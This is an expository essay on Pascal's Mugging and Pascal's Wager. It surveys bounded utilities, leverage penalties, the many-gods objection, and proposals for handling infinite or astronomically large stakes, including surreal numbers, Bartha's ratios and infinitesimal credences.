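The proof defines B(*n*) as the largest output from the first *n* programs when they are run on the input she is considering, counting only those that finish. No computable function can stay above B for ever, because some program on the list would use that function to compute a still larger output. For each *n*, de Blanc constructs a hypothesis that fits her past results and has a utility of at least B(*n*) in size. The probabilities of these hypotheses can shrink only at a computable rate, so for infinitely many *n* the probability times the utility is at least 1 in size. A sum with infinitely many terms at least that large never settles on a value.

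If a target's beliefs and values meet these conditions, she can't use expected utility to justify either paying the mugger or keeping her money. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the result to an agent who acts and observes repeatedly. He assumes that utility depends only on what the agent perceives, and concedes that this is like supposing that people care about their perceptions of their friends and not about their friends. He thinks the simplest solution may be a bounded utility function, though he also suggests an uncomputable one or a shorter list of hypotheses.

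The target could instead give up the second assumption. If she divides each hypothesis's prior by the size of its stake, multiplying by the stake afterwards restores the original prior, and the sum is finite. The theorem shows that this kind of penalty would keep the sum finite, but it gives no reason to think the penalized probabilities are correct.

### The leverage penalty

Robin Hanson, an economist, suggested such a reason in a comment on Yudkowsky's 2007 post. If a great many people's lives are at stake, any particular person is very unlikely to be the one who decides what happens to them. *Pascal's Muggle* calls this a leverage penalty and works it out by counting. Suppose that at most ten decisions can each do much to settle how a person's life goes, and that at most ten people can share the main responsibility for each decision. Then no more than 100 people can have this kind of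 power over all of *N* others. Someone who knows only that she is one of at least *N* people should put her chance of having that power at no more than 100 in *N*.

The penalty exactly cancels the advantage the mugger gains by threatening more people. If the target gives the rest of his story a credence of one in a trillion, then on this calculation her money saves at most 100 trillionths of a life, whether he threatens a thousand people or 3^^^^3. Unlike Pascal's rule for days of bliss, the penalty also has a rationale unrelated to keeping one's wallet.

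Yudkowsky's objection is that a person who accepts the penalty seems unable to learn that she is wrong. In his story, the mugger offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars. When the target refuses, he tears open the sky, and people in the next street scream. She still refuses. Her prior was one in a googolplex, so she would need evidence a googolplex times as likely if he is honest as if he is not, and no human brain could take in that much. It would always be more probable that her neurons had rearranged themselves by accident. A few days later, a colleague at her physics institute shows her some simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the observations. She rejects those too, because if they were true, our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex people, and people alive today would have far too much influence over the future. (In the Harry Potter novels,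 a Muggle is a person without magic, usually oblivious to it.)

Branwen makes a similar complaint about climate change. Billions or trillions of people may live in the coming centuries, so the penalty seems to imply that our chance of doing anything about climate change is one in billions or trillions. Yudkowsky can answer this complaint. He supposes that the reachable universe could support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that about 10¹¹ humans have lived so far. The prior chance of being one of those early humans is then about 1 in 10⁶⁸, but 226 bits of evidence are enough to overcome those odds, and our eyes supply about a million bits a second. Looking around is therefore enough to convince someone that she lives on Earth at an early date. The penalty blocks learning only when the stakes are vastly larger than anything in the known universe.

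He also found a partial repair for the larger cases. Suppose a hole in the sky is a billion times as likely to appear if the mugger is honest. Seeing it raises the target's credence from 1 in *N* to a billion in *N*. With *N* lives at stake, she expects to save a billion lives for five dollars, so she pays. She would have paid on the same evidence if the mugger had offered to save a thousand times as many people. This seems sensible, but Yudkowsky is uneasy about a person who hands over the money while insisting that it will almost certainly do no good. He says that if he saw the sky open, he would conclude his prior had been a mistake. He adds that the mugger has to produce the evidence and can't just ask him to imagine it.

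A commenter on the post pointed out that the counting argument limits how many people can have a large effect on the same life, but not how many can have a small one. Suppose the Lord of the Matrix runs simulated civilizations one after another and offers a few people in each the same bargain. For $5, he will keep one speck of dust out of one person's eye in each of the next googolplex simulations. Perhaps one person in a billion gets the offer, so being one of them isn't remarkable, yet each of them affects a googolplex others.

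### When there is only one victim

A penalty based on the number of people affected doesn't apply to the most familiar kind of threat, in which the person threatened is also the victim. If a claimant says that the target herself will be tortured for 3^^^^3 years, only one person is affected, and people's choices commonly decide their own fate.

It would apply if she counted years. Yudkowsky switches between counting people, centuries of life and points in a network of causes. If the claim is true and she refuses, her life will contain a few decades before the torture and 3^^^^3 years of it, so she would spend nearly all of her life being tortured. If she treats the present as a random moment from her life, the fact that she isn't being tortured now is strong evidence against the claim.

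But this reasoning counts equally against every very long life, including happy ones. A young Christian who hopes for eternal life would have to conclude, from her age alone, that she will almost certainly not get it. If the life is endless, the penalty reduces her credence to zero, and then no experience could change her mind. Yudkowsky restricts his argument to finite networks of causes and suspects that infinity causes the problem, so his argument gives the target of a threat of endless torture no reason to think the threat improbable.

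### Treating the threat as a bad estimate

In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator, argues that a rough estimate should move a person only a little from what she already believed. He was addressing donors who multiply a few rough guesses together, get an enormous figure for the good that a donation might do, and give accordingly. Similarly, a beer-rating website treats every beer as if it already had ten reviews at the site's average score of 3.66, so a beer with one five-star review gets about 3.78, and a beer with a hundred of them gets about 4.88.

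Karnofsky applies the same idea to the mugger with two bell curves (normal distributions). One describes what the target's life has taught her about the value of her actions. Its average is 0, and he uses its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread, as the unit. The other describes the likely error in the mugger's claim that paying him has a value of *X*. If the error has a standard deviation of *s*, Bayes' rule gives an adjusted estimate of

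*X* ÷ (*s*² + 1)

Karnofsky thinks the claim is so rough that the true value could easily be 0 or 2*X*, so he sets *s* equal to *X*. The adjusted estimate is then *X* ÷ (*X*² + 1). A claimed value of 1 counts as 0.5, 10 as about 0.1, and 1,000 as about 0.001. The more the mugger claims, the less reason the target has to pay, which fits Karnofsky's intuition that a threat to harm one person deserves more weight than a threat to harm 100.

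The result depends on both curves. If the error stayed at 1 however much the mugger claimed, the adjusted estimate would be *X* ÷ 2, and he could raise it as high as he liked. The bell curve for the target's own actions allows a chance of only about 1 in 10²³ that an action is more than ten standard deviations better than average. A curve that made enormous effects less rare could give a very different answer. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that everyday decisions can justify so much confidence about a sorcerer from another dimension. Someone who reasoned this way might be far too sure that nothing unprecedented will ever happen. Karnofsky admits that priors are hard to justify formally and says he trusts his intuitions more than his framework.

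Branwen argues that credence should fall in exact proportion as the reward grows, and he does so by ruling out the other rates. If credence falls more slowly than the reward grows, a patient mugger only has to keep raising his offer. If it falls faster, he can split the offer up, asking for a penny 2,000 times instead of $20 once and promising a small, fairly believable reward each time. The target might refuse the single deal and accept the 2,000 small ones, although they add up to the same thing. If her credence fell proportionally, she would treat them alike. Branwen adds that if the target starts out too trusting, she will lower her credence each time the mugger fails to deliver, which will limit her total losses.

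The argument against a faster fall is weaker than it looks. If one man with one doubtful power makes all 2,000 promises, he will probably keep all of them or none, so the target can judge them together. Learning from her losses also helps her little against threats, because if she pays, she never finds out whether the threat was empty and so has no reason to lower her credence.

### Choosing a prior for the answer it gives

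Hiller and Hasan's mugger accused Pascal of rationalizing, and *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* takes up the same charge, though it defends priors that fall as the stake grows. The charge is that people should form beliefs by looking at the world and then use those beliefs to decide what to do. A target who lowers her credence in a threat because she dislikes its implications reverses that order.

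Some of these proposals are more open to the charge than others. Hanson's counting argument would be just as good if nobody had thought of a mugging, and Karnofsky at least appeals to experience. Pascal has neither defence, because he changes his rule in response to the Boss's arrival.

The post replies that everyone already relies on an assumption of this kind. Suppose a coin has landed heads 99 times in a row. If all sequences of 100 tosses were equally probable at the start, the next toss would still have an even chance of landing tails. To learn anything from the first 99, a person has to start by assuming that simple patterns are more likely than complicated ones, as Occam's razor recommends. She can't defend that assumption by pointing out that it has worked in the past, because that defense relies on the same assumption. She adopts it because she couldn't learn from experience without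 it, and the post suggests that we should tolerate a prior against enormous stakes in the same way.

A commenter replied that many other assumptions would also allow people to learn, such as a preference for simple theories with an exception for one favourite complicated theory. If the only argument for Occam's razor is that it is useful, that argument hardly favours the razor over these alternatives. A prior against enormous stakes is also less necessary than a preference for simplicity. Without some preference for simplicity, nobody could learn anything, but a person without a prior against enormous stakes can still learn about coins, diseases and the weather. By de Blanc's theorem, she may be unable to compare her options by expected utility. That is a serious problem, but she could solve it without the prior by limiting her utilities or ignoring very small probabilities.

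In the discussion below the post, its author even doubts that a correct prior exists. The statistician Leonard Savage defined a person's probabilities by the bets she would choose. On that view, giving an infinite punishment a probability of zero means only that she won't act on the threat. That may be a wise policy, but if her probability only describes her refusal to pay, it can't also be her reason for refusing.

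## Counting the opposite threats

A target who pays to avoid torture is assuming that paying makes the torture less likely. She may be wrong, because some possible being might torture people for giving in to threats. To decide whether to pay, she has to ask what difference paying makes. Let *r* be her credence that she will suffer the torture if she refuses, and *q* her credence that she will suffer it if she complies. If complying costs *c* and the stake is *S*, it comes out ahead only when

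(*r* − *q*) × *S* > *c*

The claimant invites her to treat *q* as zero. If *q* equals *r*, the left side is zero however large the punishment is, and she should keep her money. If *q* is greater than *r*, a larger punishment gives her a stronger reason to refuse.

### The imam and the Professor's God

Critics of Pascal's Wager have made this argument since the eighteenth century, when the French philosopher Denis Diderot remarked that an imam could reason the same way. Philosophers now call it the many-gods objection. If a person's credence in a god who saves only Muslims is above zero, following Islam also has infinite expected utility, so she can't use Pascal's calculation to decide which religion to choose.

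Diderot's remark doesn't help the atheist, because unbelief still has only finite expected utility. Jeff Jordan, who defends the Wager, concludes that a person should choose some theistic religion and hope it is the right one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this an "ecumenical" response. If the atheist suggests a generous god who saves everybody, Duncan points out in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager* that a defender can answer that two possible gods would then save a Christian and only one would save an atheist.

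The atheist's argument needs a god who prefers atheists, and the philosopher Michael Martin described gods of this kind. *Pascal's Wager about God*, Paul Saka's article in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls one of them the Professor's God. This god rewards people who humbly remain sceptical when they lack evidence, and punishes those who adopt theism out of self-interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1983 paper by Martin that describes another god, who punishes people who wager for him and rewards those who don't. If a person has any credence in such a god, unbelief has infinite expected utility too.

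Rival gods are easy to invent. In a 1966 paper, James Cargile imagined a god for every real number, each of whom prefers contemplating that number to any other activity. Pasternack (2012), in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, collects more recent examples, including a god who rewards only people whose favorite wine is Chardonnay. The reward doesn't have to come from a god. The Stanford entry suggests pleasure machines that give people infinite utility whatever they believe, and Saka describes a Buddhism without gods in which believing in God prevents a person from reaching nirvana.

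### Tradition and simplicity

Jordan answers that we may ignore gods whom philosophers have just made up, which he calls "maximally implausible". According to Pasternack, he compares them with the possibility that a tossed coin will land on its edge or stay in the air. That could happen, but people properly treat heads and tails as the only outcomes. Jordan still considers gods with a living tradition behind them, because many generations of inquirers have examined the claims about them.

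Pasternack thinks this examination is worth little. Earlier inquirers may have been as clever as we are, but they knew less, and their traditions also held that the stars were glimmers of heaven and that demons spread disease. Atheists are also unlikely to let religious tradition decide which gods they should consider. Saka finds it hard to distinguish dismissing a god as "bizarre" from emotional prejudice. He also asks why anyone may ignore an option they admit is possible when the stakes are so high. Jordan's own example of a coin landing on its edge shows how hard this question is to answer. People ignore that possibility because they usually bet small sums, but someone who would lose 10³⁰ units if it happened could not ignore it on expected-utility grounds.

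Even if Jordan is right, his test wouldn't help a mugger, since there is no living tradition about Operators of the Seventh Dimension.

George Schlesinger, another defender of the Wager, uses it first to choose religion over unbelief and then compares the religions. He proposes that when several options have infinite expected utility, a person should choose the one most likely to bring the infinite reward. Simplicity can then break the tie, since a god with a special rule about Chardonnay seems a more complicated hypothesis than one without. He also appeals to testimony, to the sublimity of the traditional idea of God, and to the Principle of Sufficient Reason, which holds that everything has an explanation.

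Saka replies that such arguments assume too much. Someone who accepts a version of the Principle of Sufficient Reason that leads to God is probably a theist already and doesn't need the Wager. The argument gives anyone who rejects that version no reason to think theism more probable than Buddhism without gods. Saka thinks the appeals to simplicity, testimony and sublimity face similar problems.

### Comparing the gods' probabilities

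Schlesinger is surely right that the probabilities should count for something. Duncan imagines two lotteries, each drawing one ball from a million. In the first, all but one of the balls win, and in the second, only one does. If the prize is infinite happiness, a ticket for either lottery has infinite expected utility, but a ticket for the first is clearly better.

Duncan suggests replacing infinity with *H*, an arbitrarily large finite number. Let *a* be a person's credence in a god who saves only Christians, and *b* her credence in a god who saves only sceptics. Christian belief then has a higher expected utility than unbelief when

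*a* − *b* > *f* ÷ *H*

where *f* is a finite number that covers the worldly gains and losses. This is the target's condition again, with *H* as the stake. As *H* grows, *f* ÷ *H* shrinks towards zero, so for practical purposes the more probable god wins. It is therefore not enough for the atheist to say that the sceptics' god *might* exist. That god has to be at least as probable as the Christians' god.

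Duncan argues that nobody can tell which of the two gods is more probable. He thinks the New Testament is some evidence for the Christians' god, though extremely weak, while the sceptics' god has no scripture at all. But he finds both gods morally suspect, because a perfect being wouldn't deny people salvation over innocent beliefs, just as a good teacher wouldn't give Halloween candy to every child except the one with red hair. He therefore puts the probability of each god at a small fraction of 1% at most. He thinks the sceptics' god is slightly less unjust, because it rewards people for respecting the evidence.

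Scripture is therefore evidence for one god and morality for the other, and Duncan doubts that human judgement is precise enough to detect a difference in probability of, say, 0.001% between them. His conclusion depends on his low opinion of the New Testament as evidence. Someone who trusts the Gospels more will think the Christians' god is clearly more probable, and even a slight difference in probability is decisive if the stake is large enough.

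### Many muggers

Hiller and Hasan extend the many-gods objection to Bostrom's mugger. In their dialogue, Pascal is about to hand over his wallet when the Mysterious Stranger interrupts. The Stranger asks the mugger to imagine that Pascal turns down an offer of 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss, and that one of the mugger's companions then gives Pascal the same number of days *because* he refused. The mugger says this is outlandish and won't happen. But he has been insisting that anything possible has a probability above zero, so he has to accept that the Stranger's story does too.

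The Stranger then asks for a lower limit on the probability that something equally wonderful will happen to Pascal if he keeps his wallet, and asks whether it is any lower than the limit Pascal might have given for the mugger's promise. The mugger can only reply that he has given his word and that the other possibilities are idle speculation.

Hiller and Hasan call a possibility "decision-theoretically salient" once a person has taken account of it in a decision. They explain that the mugger's trick is to make one remote possibility salient without mentioning the opposite possibilities, in which Pascal gets the same reward for refusing. Pascal can discount the offer once he notices them.

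The Stranger pairs each strange result of paying with a strange result of refusing that has the same probability and the same value, so the two sets have equal totals. For example, Pascal's wallet might grow wings and land in the mugger's sink if he pays, or in his own sink if he refuses. Pascal is at first inclined to say that each strange outcome is equally likely whatever he does, but the wallet is more likely to land in the mugger's sink if the mugger has taken it home.

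Hiller and Hasan don't think we may ignore small risks in general. Their Pascal avoids frivolous drives because his car's emissions are more likely to make the world slightly worse than slightly better. He also steps back from the mugger, who might knock him out. The mugger objects that the blow could fall at any of countless instants, and that the chance of it falling at a particular instant may be smaller than the chance of the magical reward. If Pascal may ignore the reward, he should be able to ignore each possible blow too. The Stranger answers that stepping back makes a blow less likely at every instant without making a matching blow more likely. The same is true of slowing down to avoid a collision.

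In these everyday cases, we know enough about causes to say which act is safer. Hiller and Hasan think we can't do this with the mugger, whose powers would violate what we know about causes. They also believe that at least some of the risks in Balfour's pub dialogue cancel out, but they leave the argument for another occasion. Balfour's story looks like a harder case for them, because breweries and vaccine factories work by ordinary causes.

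### Whether the threats cancel exactly

Yudkowsky had already rejected this kind of reply in *Pascal's Mugging*. He thinks the many possible gods defeat Pascal's original Wager, because its stakes are all supposedly infinite and infinities are "all the same size". (Whether one infinity can be subtracted from another is a separate problem.) But when the stakes are finite, the opposite threats have to cancel exactly, or any remaining difference will decide what to do.

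Suppose the target thinks the torture has a probability of 10⁻²⁰ if she refuses and 0.9999 × 10⁻²⁰ if she complies. The stake is 10³⁰ units.

- If she refuses, the expected loss from torture is 10⁻²⁰ × 10³⁰ = 10¹⁰ units.
- If she complies, it is 0.9999 × 10¹⁰ units.
- The difference is 0.0001 × 10¹⁰ = 10⁶ units.

The opposite threats have cancelled 99.99% of the original expected loss, but complying is still worth a million units to her, so she should comply if it means giving up 5 units. She would be better off refusing only if the two probabilities agreed to within one part in two billion. If the claimant then made the punishment a thousand times worse, they would have to agree to within one part in two trillion, and nobody can judge probabilities about gods or Operators that finely.

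Torture could just as easily be slightly more likely if she complied, and then she should refuse, even if the claimant offered her a fortune. In both cases, a difference in probability far too small for her to notice outweighs everything else she cares about.

The differences would be harmless if *r* and *q* started low enough and fell at least in proportion to the stake. But then she would already be safe from the claimant without considering any opposite threats.

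### Having no reason to favour either side

The Stranger admits that some of these possibilities may be objectively more likely than others. He says only that Pascal has "no reason" to give one set a greater total expected value than the other. The two sets cancel only if lacking such a reason justifies treating their totals as exactly equal.

Ignorance sometimes justifies giving two possibilities equal credence. Suppose Pascal has to bet on a bent coin and doesn't know which side the bend favours. His credence in heads should be exactly a half, even though the coin's real chance of landing heads is probably different. He knows nothing about heads that he doesn't also know about tails, so swapping the two labels wouldn't change his evidence.

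Many strange possibilities are like this. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post points out that if we live in a simulation, typing "QWERTYUIOP" might cause a vast amount of death and suffering in the world outside it. He types the letters anyway because he has no evidence that typing them is more dangerous than not typing them.

A spoken threat is different, because swapping the labels would change the evidence. The claimant has said that he will torture the target if she refuses, and nobody has said that they will torture her if she complies. When the same commenter asked why refusing should make the deaths more likely, another answered, "Because he said so", and added that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. A third replied that this may not be true of a being from outside the Matrix. The claimant's word may count in his favour, or it may count against him, as Hiller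 and Hasan argue, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if it made no difference.

"No reason to favour either side" might instead mean that Pascal can't compare the two sides. A little more evidence would distinguish this from judging them equal. Suppose the mugger performs a card trick that Pascal can't explain, making it very slightly more probable that the mugger has magic powers and will keep his promise. If the two sides were exactly equal before, paying is now better, and Pascal should hand over his wallet if the reward is large enough. If he still sees no reason to pay, he couldn't tell which side was greater in the first place.

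Most people would probably react to the card trick in the second way, but this protects them less than exact equality would. Suppose the target can say only that *r* and *q* both lie between 0 and 10⁻²⁰. With a stake of 10³⁰ units, complying might be worth anything from −10¹⁰ to +10¹⁰ units. Subtracting the 5 units she loses by complying hardly changes that range, so the calculation doesn't settle whether she should comply or refuse. Duncan says the Wager likewise favours neither belief nor unbelief.

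She could add a rule that when she can't compare the remote consequences of her options, she decides by the consequences she can compare. Complying costs money, so she would refuse. The rule is reasonable, but it isn't part of traditional decision theory, which, as Hájek and Jackson note, assumes perfectly sharp probabilities. She no longer has any. Hiller and Hasan say that classical decision theory can handle the mugger as it stands, but their claim requires the two sides to be equal, not just hard to compare.

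### The naming game

Both the original threat and its opposites are easy to invent. The philosopher David Thorstad calls this the naming game in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025), a post on his blog, *Reflective Altruism*. One person names a god who rewards faith, and another names a god who finds it amusing to send believers to hell. Somebody else might suggest a god who punishes believers unless their name is Carol. Anyone can always name another god, so the game never ends. Thorstad thinks the right response to the many-gods objection, if there is one, probably depends on how likely the gods are relative to one another, not on who can name more of them.

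Some people who think we should give priority to the far future argue that even a 1% chance of enormous stakes is enough to support their case. This argument is Thorstad's main target, and he objects that they haven't justified the 1%. He compares it to the chance of a future in which everyone is tied up and has to listen to endless Christmas carols. He would give this a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, since it is implausible to begin with and nobody has offered much evidence for it.

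He adds that most strong claims about the future must have very low probabilities, because they contradict one another. If only one story on a list can be true, at most 100 of them can have a probability of 1%, and at most a million can have a probability of one in a million. People can easily invent more stories than that. A claimant who says "you have to admit there's at least a 1% chance" therefore needs to give a reason for the figure. A target who invents an opposite god and assumes it is just as probable as the one in the threat also needs to give a reason.

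Richard Yetter Chappell, one of the philosophers Thorstad criticises, replied in the comments on a copy of the post. He says he was explaining how expected value works and used 1% only as an illustration. He also points out that he had made an exception for opposite possibilities that cancel out. He thinks people can reasonably disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with, and that neither side should assume the other has the burden of proof.

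They disagree about the claim that the risk of human extinction is high now but will soon fall and stay low. Chappell finds this far more credible than a future of endless carols. Another commenter argues that people want to avoid disasters and are likely to work towards that, while hardly anyone wants endless carols. This is a real asymmetry, based on something we know about people. The target has no similar reason to think that gods or Operators are more likely to punish refusal than compliance, except what the claimant has told her.

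A low enough credence can be reason enough to dismiss a story when the stakes are the size Thorstad discusses. If 10⁵⁰ future lives depend on a story with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the expected number of lives at stake is only 10⁻⁵⁰. But Yudkowsky's mugger threatens 3^^^^3 people, and dividing that number by 10¹⁰⁰ makes no noticeable difference.

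## How bad a punishment can count as being

The target has to judge for herself how bad the threatened punishment would be, although the claimant has so far been free to put any number on it. Even if she believed the whole threat, she would still have to decide how endless torture compares with losing $5. She might treat the torture as infinitely bad, give every punishment a finite value but set no limit on how large that value can be, or set a limit that no punishment can exceed.

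### Minus infinity

Mathematicians can add two extra elements, ∞ and −∞, to the ordinary numbers. Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, sets out the usual rules for calculating with them:

- Any positive number times −∞ is −∞.
- Any ordinary number plus −∞ is −∞.
- Zero times ∞ is zero.
- ∞ plus −∞ is undefined.

Suppose the target thinks that refusing carries a one-in-a-million chance of endless torture, and that complying carries a one-in-a-trillion chance because she might be obeying the wrong god. If the torture has a utility of −∞, refusing has an expected utility of 10⁻⁶ × −∞ and complying has an expected utility of 10⁻¹² × −∞. Both equal −∞, so the two acts tie, although refusing is a million times more likely to lead to torture. The $5 makes no difference either, since subtracting 5 from −∞ leaves −∞. An endless mild headache would also add up to −∞, so on this scale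 it is as bad as endless torture.

If someone has some chance of heaven as well as hell, her expected utility is undefined. *Surreal Decisions* (Chen and Rubio, 2020) describes a coin that brings infinite happiness if it lands heads and infinite misery if it lands tails. One version of the coin favours heads by 9 to 1, and another favours tails by 9 to 1. Anybody would choose the first, but expected utility theory gives no reason to, because both calculations end in ∞ − ∞.

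Infinite rewards cause ties as well, which is why tossing a coin to decide whether to believe in God came out as good as believing. Much worse odds don't change this. Hájek and Jackson imagine a person who will wager for God only if ticket number 1 wins a lottery with a million tickets. Her expected utility is

(1/1,000,000 × ∞) + (999,999/1,000,000 × a finite number) = ∞

A mixed strategy leaves the choice between acts to chance. *Waging War on Pascal's Wager* (Hájek 2003) builds on earlier points by Richard Jeffrey and Antony Duff to argue that nearly everything a person does is a mixed strategy. Someone who ignores the Wager and goes for a beer still has some chance of ending up a believer, so having the beer also has infinite expected utility, and so does worshipping the devil. If all acts are equally good, there is no point in thinking about what to do, and Hájek concludes that decision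 theory can't use infinite utilities of this kind.

A pure threat avoids this objection only if complying reduces the chance of torture to exactly zero. Suppose it does, and that refusing might bring endless torture. Tossing a coin to decide whether to comply then has an expected utility of −∞, while complying outright has a finite one, so the target should comply outright. Hájek and Jackson mention a later version of the Wager in which damnation has a utility of −∞ and the argument is valid. But a convert might lose her faith, and a target who pays today might refuse tomorrow, so the reasoning that Hájek applied to the beer applies here too. Every act has some chance of ending in torture, so all acts have the same expected utility, −∞.

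People who threaten infinite punishment can't cite Pascal as an authority for it. Some commentators think he considered damnation infinitely bad, but Hájek and Jackson find this hard to reconcile with the *Pensées*, where he says that God's "justice to the outcast is less vast" than his mercy towards the elect.

Ties like these are hard to accept, as Duncan's two lotteries showed. Schlesinger's rule would break them by choosing the act most likely to bring the infinite reward. But Bartha notes the complaint that this rule is ad hoc unless it is part of a general theory of preference.

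### Continuity

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences satisfy a few axioms will choose as if she were maximizing expected utility. One of the axioms, continuity, requires that if she prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C*, there is some gamble between *A* and *C* that she finds exactly as good as *B*.

Hájek and Jackson explain the continuity axiom with an imaginary dial that controls a probability. Suppose the dial sets the target's chance of being tortured forever if she keeps her $5, and that paying would make her safe. She prefers to keep the money when the chance is zero and to pay when it is 1. Continuity requires a setting in between at which she is indifferent. If the torture is infinitely bad, no such setting exists, because she prefers to pay whenever the chance is above zero, even if it is one in a googolplex.

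Bartha credits the philosopher Edward McClennen with an objection to Pascal's Wager. The Wager tells people to maximize expected utility, and the usual reason for doing so is that it follows from the axioms of expected utility theory. Infinite utilities violate several of those axioms, including continuity. Someone who threatens an infinite punishment therefore can't use the standard argument for the rule he wants his target to follow.

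He might reply that continuity is wrong about hell, and that any sane person would give up $5 to remove even the smallest chance of it, but few people live that way. Someone who believes that people who die unprepared go to hell, and who drives to the cinema before making her peace with God, accepts a slightly higher chance of hell in return for a film. She may be weak or thoughtless, but if hell is infinitely bad and staying at home would reduce her risk at all, no film could justify the trip.

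### Repairs and what they cost

Bartha keeps infinite value but replaces utilities with ratios. Each ratio compares two outcomes, measured from a baseline that is no better than either. An outcome *A* is infinitely good relative to *B* if a person would give up *B* for any chance, however small, of getting *A* instead of the baseline. She should choose the act with the highest expected value relative to the best possible outcome. In the Wager, salvation counts as 1 and everything else as 0, so if the probability of God's existence is *q*, wagering for God is worth *q* and tossing a coin to decide whether to wager is worth *q* ÷ 2.

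For a threat, the baseline can be the endless torture itself. Someone who would pay $5 to avoid any chance of torture gives every outcome without torture a value of 1 and every outcome with it a value of 0. The expected value of an act is then her probability of escaping torture. In the earlier example, that is 1 − 10⁻⁶ if she refuses and 1 − 10⁻¹² if she complies, so she should comply.

This removes the tie, but it assumes what the claimant needs to prove. Bartha acknowledges that the argument starts from a preference for any chance of salvation over any worldly prize, and that it aims to make sense of Pascal's own preferences, not to convince everyone else. A target who would accept a tiny chance of hell to keep $5 has different preferences, and nothing in the theory shows that she is wrong.

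Chen and Rubio use surreal numbers, which the mathematician John Conway invented. These include an infinite number ω that is larger than every ordinary number but otherwise behaves much like one. Half of ω is smaller than ω, ω + 1 is larger, and ω − ω is 0. If happiness is worth ω and misery −ω, the coin that favours heads by 9 to 1 is worth 0.9ω − 0.1ω = 0.8ω, and the coin that favours tails is worth −0.8ω. Believing in God outright is better than any mixed strategy.

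If infinite stakes can differ in size, the Wager loses its main attraction, which was that it worked whatever the evidence. A believer in one god then has to compare the probabilities of all the others, so Chen and Rubio conclude that Pascal offers no way around the evidence. Hájek objects instead that a reward of ω is worse than a reward of ω + 1, whereas Pascal thought that nothing could be better than salvation and that adding one to infinity leaves it unchanged.

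Surreal numbers also let a claimant raise an infinite stake. In one of Chen and Rubio's examples, a person has a credence of 0.5 in Zeus, who rewards his followers and damns everyone else, and a credence of only 0.1 in Apollo, who rewards atheists. If Apollo's reward is of a higher order of infinity than any reward or punishment from Zeus, she should be an atheist. A claimant whose target fears some other hell more can therefore threaten her with a larger infinity. Another repair that Hájek considers measures earthly and heavenly goods on two separate scales and lets any heavenly gain outweigh every earthly one. The claimant could do much the same here, because if there can be two scales, he can always propose a third that outweighs both.

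Hájek also considers comparing endless pleasures by their long-run averages. A bottomless cognac that gives 2 units of pleasure an hour is then better than a bottomless coffee that gives 1, though both add up to infinity. The same method would make endless torture worse than an endless headache. But a finite period has no effect on an average over infinite time, so a million years of torture followed by eternal nothingness would count as zero.

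Bartha's ratios and the surreal numbers share a more serious problem. With a large finite stake, the target could ignore opposite threats only if their probabilities were almost exactly equal, but with an infinite stake the probabilities must be exactly equal or differ by less than every positive real number. If they differ by more than that, she must devote her whole life to reducing the chance of torture, even if she can reduce it only by one part in a googolplex.

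### Credences that could cancel an infinite stake

The target could leave the punishment infinite and multiply it by an unusual credence. A credence of zero works, but it seems to require complete certainty that the threat is false. Hájek and Jackson point out that probability theory sometimes gives a probability of zero to things that might happen. A radium atom could decay at exactly noon, but there are so many other instants at which it could decay that the probability of this one is zero. Perhaps there are also so many possible gods that each has a probability of zero.

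Some philosophers would rather give the threat an infinitesimal credence, a positive number smaller than every positive real number. Hájek discusses this reply, which he credits to Graham Oppy. If the target's credence in the threat is 1/ω and the punishment is −ω, her expected loss is 1 unit, so she can keep her $5 if it is worth more than 1 unit to her. An infinitesimal credence would also let her refuse any threat of finite punishment.

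Someone might try to justify an infinitesimal credence in any one god by dividing her belief evenly among infinitely many rival gods. But she has to consider every god who would punish her for refusing, and if there are infinitely many of those, their combined probability may be ordinary even though each one's is infinitesimal. An even division is also hard to defend, because some gods are simpler or better attested than others.

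An infinitesimal credence of 1/ω doesn't solve the problem, because the claimant can raise the punishment to −ω², and −ω² × 1/ω is still infinite. And by Bayes' rule, no finite likelihood ratio can turn an infinitesimal credence into an ordinary one. A target who began with an infinitesimal credence would be like the woman in Yudkowsky's story who watched the sky tear open and still refused to believe the mugger. Chen and Rubio imagine a man named Blaise who at first won't sell his ticket to salvation at any price, but becomes willing to sell after seeing "tons of evidence" that it is a fake. They think his credence has become infinitesimal. But if he began with an ordinary credence, Bayes' rule implies that only infinitely strong evidence could make it infinitesimal.

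A person's credence may also be imprecise. Hájek and Jackson ask how probable it is that your neighbour has a can of tuna in the pantry, and few people could give an exact figure. A target might likewise say only that the probability of the threat is somewhere between 0 and one in a billion. Her expected loss is zero at the bottom of that range and infinite everywhere else, so the calculation doesn't require her to comply. This result depends on the range including zero, because if it started at any positive ordinary number, however small, every credence in it would give an infinite loss. Susanna Rinard, a philosopher, has argued that if God's existence is neither necessary nor impossible, it is irrational to have a credence range that includes zero, just as it is irrational to have a credence of zero.

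Finally, the target might have no credence in the threat. Pascal wrote that reason can decide nothing about God, and Hájek and Jackson compare this to tossing a coin about which we know nothing, not even whether it is fair. Without a probability, the target cannot calculate an expected utility. This may be a reasonable attitude to a God beyond human understanding, but it is less reasonable towards a stranger in an alley. If the target would bet her house that he is lying, she must think it very improbable that he is telling the truth. And if she really had no credence, expected utility theory would give her no reason either to comply or to refuse.

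### Large finite punishments

The claimant can avoid all these difficulties by promising a finite reward large enough to persuade even the member of the Wager's audience with the lowest nonzero credence. If that person has a credence of one in 10¹⁰⁰ and would give up 5 units by wagering, any reward above 5 × 10¹⁰⁰ units is enough.

The same finite figure also works for a punishment, without the problems that infinity caused. Tossing a coin to decide whether to comply removes only half of the danger, so complying outright is better. With a stake of 5 × 10¹⁰⁰ units, the target is indifferent to paying when the chance of the punishment is one in 10¹⁰⁰. Hájek finds it ironic that a God who offers a large enough finite reward would give people a better reason to believe than one who offers an infinite reward.

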